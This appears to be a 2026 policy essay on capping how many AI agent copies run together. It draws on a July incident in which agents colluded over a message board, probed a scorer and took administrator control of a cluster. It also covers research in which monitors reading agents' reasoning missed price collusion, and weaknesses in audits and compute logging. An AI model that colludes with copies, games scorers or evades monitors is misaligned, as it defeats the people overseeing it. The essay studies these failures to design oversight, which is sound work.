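The outside investigation of the July incident shows roughly what it takes to understand a large group of agents afterwards. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used about $400,000 worth of AI models, which OpenAI provided free. They had about 1,300 transcripts, so each cost roughly $300 to study. At that rate, a similar study of 20,000 agents would cost about $6 million. Routine monitoring should be far cheaper, because the investigators searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour and then followed up what they found.

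The messages were hard to read even with that budget. About 87% of the 1.2 million entries on the board were fragments of some 5,900 files that agents had split up to share. Someone reading the entries one at a time would have seen mostly meaningless text. The investigators reassembled about three quarters of the files but examined far fewer.

The AI models that did most of the reading were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also missed some of the cases they were looking for. The models wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to use much of the output from several searches. The investigators thought a careful person would have avoided most of these mistakes, but people alone could not have covered the material in the time available.

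Complete records made a large difference. The roughly 285 transcripts available on the second visit covered only about 30% of the agents' activity. With the full set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen board messages to the exact action that sent each one. A developer that wants to work out later which agent did what has to save each agent's actions and reasoning along with its messages.

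### Can a language model recognise collusion?

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tests whether language models can recognise collusion by reading the reasoning of agents that set prices. In each game, two copies of a small DeepSeek model, with seven billion weights, competed for 300 rounds. The researchers measured collusion by the agents' profits:

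Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 when the agents earn as much as a monopoly would. Agents told only to maximise profit earned an average of 27.36 each. The competitive profit was 22.30 and the monopoly profit was 33.75, so Δ was (27.36 − 22.30)/(33.75 − 22.30), or 0.44.

The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity while it reasoned, to make it compete or collude more. This moved Δ from 0.01 to 0.78. Another copy of the model read the reasoning and estimated the probability that the agents were colluding, but its estimate stayed between 32% and 34%. The researchers repeated the test with seven models from several developers, and none of their estimates tracked the change either.

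This result is a serious warning against relying on agents' reasoning alone, but the test was narrow. The researchers altered the model's internals, which may have made its reasoning less informative than an ordinary model's. The agents could also collude simply by matching prices, whereas a plot to break into a server requires explicit steps. The agents' reasoning did change noticeably when the researchers explicitly told them to collude.

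The collusion was visible in the prices but not in the reasoning, so a developer should monitor what copies do as well as what they write. The alert that finally exposed the July agents came from a tool that monitored their actions.

Telling the agents that someone was watching had little effect. Δ fell from 0.44 to 0.28 with a warning that their behaviour would be monitored, but the margins of error overlap. It stayed at 0.44 with a warning that their thoughts would be monitored, and fell only to 0.39 when another agent acted as a warden and imposed fines.

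### Borrowing from cartel law

Competition authorities have other ways to break up a conspiracy, and many of them rely on its members exposing one another. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) suggest how developers could adapt these methods to groups of AI agents. Most of their suggestions are untested on groups like the ones in this field, so the case for them depends mainly on how closely such groups resemble human conspiracies.

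A leniency programme spares the first cartel member to confess. When the European Union fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. A developer could similarly let the first copy that reports a plot keep its reward while the others lose theirs. This would work only if each copy cared about its own reward, because copies with a shared goal have no reason to race to confess. The threat of punishment is also weak, because resetting or slightly retraining a copy can wipe out its record.

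Paying for reports may be more promising. Avalon-M1-Mini's agents almost stopped reporting some kinds of misconduct during training that never rewarded it, so rewarding reports might preserve the habit. It could also encourage false ones. Suppose a correct report earns r and a false one costs f. A copy that thinks there is a probability p of a real plot gains by reporting if

p × r > (1 − p) × f

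If the developer wants copies to report whenever they are at least 20% sure, it should set the penalty f at a quarter of r. A higher penalty would discourage copies from reporting useful suspicions, and a lower one would lead to more false reports.

The developer must also be able to verify the reports. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could take turns colluding and reporting one another to collect the rewards, and that looking for misconduct may distract them from their work. A copy can also take part in collusion without recognising it, so the pricing agents may have had nothing they could report.

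Audits can work even if no copy is willing to confess. Idowu and colleagues recommend checking agents both when a monitor raises an alert and at random, so that agents can't predict when they will be checked. Random audits work best against large plots. If a developer closely examines a random 5% of its agents, it has a 40% chance of examining at least one of ten plotters, but a 99% chance of examining at least one of 100.

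Auditors still have to distinguish collusion from coincidence, since copies with the same weights often act alike without communicating. To check, the developer can rerun the task with the messages removed. If the copies make the same choices again, they probably didn't need the messages to coordinate. Blocking the messages would not fix the shared behaviour, which may still be harmful.

Idowu and colleagues also suggest regularly replacing agents, moving them between groups and mixing different models, because stable groups of similar agents collude more easily. This would disrupt research that depends on agents remembering earlier work, and the July incident suggests it may not be enough. Agents that arrived during the attack joined it very quickly after reading the board, so replacing the copies would have achieved little while the messages remained. The group was also already mixed, with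 GPT-5.6 Sol agents working alongside the research model. Both models came from OpenAI, and one from another developer might have been less likely to join in, but nobody has tested that.

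## Where should a limit be set, and would it hold?

Audits will miss some plots and take time to expose others. A cap on copies would limit how much a group could do undetected, but the developer first has to work out how many copies are too many.

### Deriving a number

Suppose the output of N copies grows as N^λ, and a group becomes dangerous once it can do K times as much as one copy. The number of copies at which danger begins is then

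D = K^(1/λ)

and the cap has to be lower than D. If danger begins at ten times one copy's level, D is 100 copies at a λ of 0.5 and 27 at a λ of 0.7, the two ends of Ord's range.

| Danger begins at | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times one copy's level | 6 copies | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 times | 56 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 times | 316 | 100 | 27 | 10 |
| 100 times | 100,000 | 10,000 | 720 | 100 |

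A small error in λ can make the cap useless. A developer that assumes λ is 0.5 might allow 90 copies. If λ is really 0.7, those copies can do 23 times as much as one, more than twice the dangerous level. A developer that assumes 0.7 when λ is really 0.5 might allow only 26 copies, which holds the group to about half the dangerous level and loses research for no gain in safety.

Estimates of λ range from about 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the task and on what researchers count as output. Setting a limit requires the value for harmful tasks, which may differ from the value for research. K is at least as hard to estimate, because it depends on how much work it takes to cause a catastrophe.

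Some dangers appear at a specific number of copies rather than growing along a curve. The July agents' experiments with the scorer needed one agent to submit an answer and another to observe the result, so the ability to run them appears at two copies, whatever the value of λ.

Each better model also lowers the limit. Suppose λ is 0.5 and one copy of a new model can do twice as much as one copy of the old model. The dangerous level is then five times what one copy can do, instead of ten times, and D falls from 100 copies to 25. A second doubling lowers D to about six, and after a third, two copies are enough to reach the dangerous level. After a fourth, a single copy exceeds it and no cap can help. Better safeguards could slow this decline by increasing the amount of work an attack takes.

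### Testing whole groups

A developer can measure some of this instead of guessing. It would run a dangerous-capability evaluation, such as a test of whether a model can break into a computer network, on groups of one, ten, 100 and more copies, with and without messages between them. How success grows with group size gives a λ for the harmful task, and comparing the two conditions shows how much communication adds. The developer should also test a single agent with as many tokens as the whole group, to check whether the extra tokens explain the result.

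Isolated copies are easier to test than copies that communicate. The developer can run one copy 1,000 times and calculate how often at least one copy in a group of ten or 100 would have succeeded. Copies that exchange messages affect one another, so the developer has to run the whole group each time. If ten groups of 100 all fail, a group's true chance of success could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a chance above 5%, 59 groups in a row would have to fail, which requires running 5,900 agents. At the $4 an hour per agent that Chen and colleagues reported, ten-hour runs would cost about $236,000, less than the outside investigators of the July incident spent on AI models.

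Wang and colleagues' browser attacks used nearly this design. Their small teams did better than a single team of 100, so a developer that tests only one large, open group could miss the most dangerous way to arrange the same copies. Anthropic's tests of small teams on web searches and programming provide little evidence about attacks by 100 copies.

These tests are themselves risky, as the July attack showed when it began during a test of hacking ability. A developer should start with small groups and move to larger ones only while the results stay well short of the dangerous level. It should also avoid extrapolating far, since a cap no higher than the largest group it has tested is easier to defend than one calculated from the formula.

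Existing laws mostly set thresholds based on the computation used to train a model, which doesn't increase when more copies run. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, explains that the EU AI Act applies extra requirements to general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and that California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. The EU's code of practice also requires developers to account for inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it runs. Inference compute increases both when more copies run and when one copy thinks for longer, and an assessor who tested only longer thinking would not learn what a group of copies can do.

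### When each copy thinks for longer

Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much computing power to do its work well, the same chips can run only 1% as many.

A cap on copies would encourage the same trade. A developer that has to cut its group from 10,000 copies to 100 can use the idle chips to give each remaining copy 100 times as many tokens. If extra tokens keep helping, a group's output is

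t × N^λ

where t is the number of tokens per copy, relative to before. The original group's output is 100 at a λ of 0.5 and about 630 at a λ of 0.7. The capped group's output is 1,000 or about 2,500. The cap has made the group four to ten times as productive, because the developer now loses less to duplication and coordination.

In practice the gain would be smaller. Ord notes that the benefit of extra inference often levels off after computing power has grown a few hundredfold or a few thousandfold, though developers keep finding ways to push that point back. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computing power as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. A copy also can't write 100 times as fast, so the capped group would need far longer to use its tokens, giving staff more time to notice a problem. But a developer could shorten that time by letting one session follow many lines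 of reasoning in parallel, which amounts to running more copies.

A cap on copies therefore has to be combined with a limit on tokens or time, and the cap has to count parallel lines of reasoning as copies.

| Limit on | What it holds down | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | Parallel attempts, and the number of possible plotters | Tokens per copy, length of the run, a stronger model |
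| Tokens per copy | How long each copy can think | The number of copies |
| Total tokens per day | The group's combined thinking | How many copies share the tokens, and a stronger model |
| Total computing power | Thinking and experiments together | How the developer divides it, and more efficient software |
| The model's capability | What one copy can do | The number of copies and their messages |

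One advantage of limiting total computing power rather than the number of copies is that the developer can rearrange the copies as it likes without exceeding a ceiling on the group's output. If N copies share a fixed budget of C tokens, each gets C/N, and the group's output is C × N^(λ−1). With λ below 1, that is never more than one copy could achieve with the whole budget. The ceiling is only approximate, because teams of agents in Zarov and colleagues' study sometimes beat a single agent that used as many tokens.

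Total computing power is a poor guide to the risk of collusion. A thousand copies that mostly reason may use no more of it than ten copies that run large experiments, but the larger group has far more potential accomplices. A limit on total computing power also weakens with time. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes a large fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, thanks to better training methods. A limit that was safe one year could therefore allow a more capable group the next.

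### Counting copies inside a company

To enforce a cap, someone has to know how many copies are running. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing work and let an outside auditor check the log. They want to verify limits on the share of computing power that goes to making models more capable, but the same records could support a cap on copies. Each entry would give the user and the type of chip, and entries for running a model would also give the model and the number of tokens it handled. Entries for research jobs would also link to the agent that started the job and to any agents the job started. An auditor could follow these links through every level of delegation and count all the agents.

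This works only for copies that appear in the log. Agents that gain administrator control of a cluster, as OpenAI's did in July, might be able to start unlogged copies. The count should therefore come from the system that assigns chips to jobs, and agents should not be able to change it.

Outsiders would find a cap on copies much harder to verify than a share of computing power. Dean and Larsen think that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to show whether capabilities research uses 20% of a company's computing power or 66%, the shares in their example with and without a slowdown. But if a company had enough computing power to run a million copies, 6% of it could run 60,000, which is 600 times a cap of 100, without the auditor noticing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance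 Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction on AI research has this weakness, because a company can move forbidden work to computers that nobody is monitoring.

An evaluator who works inside the company could check the count more directly. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. An evaluator could similarly report whether a company had kept to its cap without revealing what the copies were working on. Anthropic reports in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. It would be useful to report the number of copies working together as well, because that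 number can grow tenfold while all the shares of computing power stay the same.

A company's customers may run far more copies than its own researchers do, so a cap that included them would close the business. But if the cap left them out, the company could run its research through a customer's account. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, identifies a similar loophole in its own proposals, where an outside firm could use a company's models to generate training data and sell the data back. It suggests that companies agree not to buy such data, and that auditors and protected whistleblowers help check that they comply. For a cap on copies, the simplest rule would be to count every copy that works on the company's research, whoever pays for it.

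Companies could also relabel research agents as product tests. Westover and Sheffield (2026) address the same problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, which considers how to decide which work makes models more capable. They prefer a definition that catches some harmless work to one that misses work that matters. A cap on research copies could likewise err toward counting too many agents, with one exception for monitors. Counting monitors would discourage companies from running them, so the rule could exempt any monitor that cannot write to the agents it watches.

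Someone also needs the authority to raise the cap. The research team is a bad choice because it gains most from a higher cap and is least likely to want a delay. AI Futures Project wants companies to make a named person responsible for responding to signs of misaligned behaviour, with the power to withdraw a model from internal use. The same person could control the cap and raise it only after tests on a larger group of copies. Since the safe limit is lower for a more capable model, the old cap should lapse when a new model arrives, and the company should run only a small group of copies until it has repeated the tests.

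### Limits on how capable a model is

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a different kind of limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal names no first limit, nobody to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, reads it as a way of having no limits.

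OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

Perplexity depends on the model's weights, so running 1,000 copies doesn't change it. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They teach models to cooperate later, through reinforcement learning, so perplexity wouldn't reflect that training either.

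Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The first objection applies even more strongly to groups of AIs, because their size, roles and messages all come after pretraining.

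Neither OpenAI's two principles nor a limit on loss would set a number of copies, but OpenAI's proposal could affect that number indirectly. Its first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and ten copies are much easier to monitor than 10,000. An assessor could also take "how capable superintelligence becomes" to mean the capability of a whole group, as Ngo's idea of a "collective AGI" would suggest.

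A limit on capability and a cap on copies would work better together than either would alone. In the formula for D, a limit on capability keeps K from falling with each new model, so a cap that is safe today stays safe for longer. Without a cap, a developer at the capability limit could still get a more powerful group by running more copies.

### What competition does to a cap

A developer that caps its copies when its rivals don't gives them an advantage. A rival with ten times as many equally good copies works about three to five times as fast, so a project that takes the capped developer 30 days would take the rival six to ten days. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports. It argues for shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

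Amodei also wants rules that bind every company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposes a speed limit on AI that improves AI. He also argues that one company's good example can spread, because recruits and customers start to ask other companies for the same practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's effort to stay in front also induces others to race. Other companies could easily copy a published cap, but they would have a strong commercial reason not to.

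Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly better model can help improve its successors. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which Häggström considers hopelessly short (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

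As worded, Anthropic's commitment covers only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, so the company could put thousands of copies of a new model to work on alignment from the first day. After two weeks, the commitment would no longer restrict capabilities research either.

Some proposals to slow AI would increase the number of copies doing alignment research. AI Futures Project suggests that companies devote at least 25% of their computing power to safety research, starting from perhaps 5%, and publish the results and most of the code. Publication removes much of the incentive to disguise other work as safety research, but it doesn't stop the copies from colluding. The group says a different kind of rule, based on each company's overall level of risk, would encourage burdensome precautions, including information bottlenecks between internal AIs. Such a rule could take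 account of the number of copies without setting a specific cap.

### Is a cap worth having?

The best argument for a cap is that a company can impose one today without understanding its model's goals or reasoning, and that having fewer copies makes every other safeguard easier to run. If 100 agents had joined the July board instead of 1,200, a screener that wrongly flags 1% of messages would have given staff about five hours of false alarms to check instead of 58. The delay a cap causes is also most useful when a model is new and the developer knows least about it.

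The most serious argument against a strict cap is that it would push developers away from running many human-level researchers and towards building a single, stronger system. A developer that can't add copies gains more from making each copy more capable. If a better model is more dangerous than ten copies of a worse one, the cap would increase the risk.

That argument is convincing against a cap alone, but much weaker against a cap combined with a limit on capability. Under both limits, developers could still improve their safeguards and show through tests on larger groups that they can run more copies safely.
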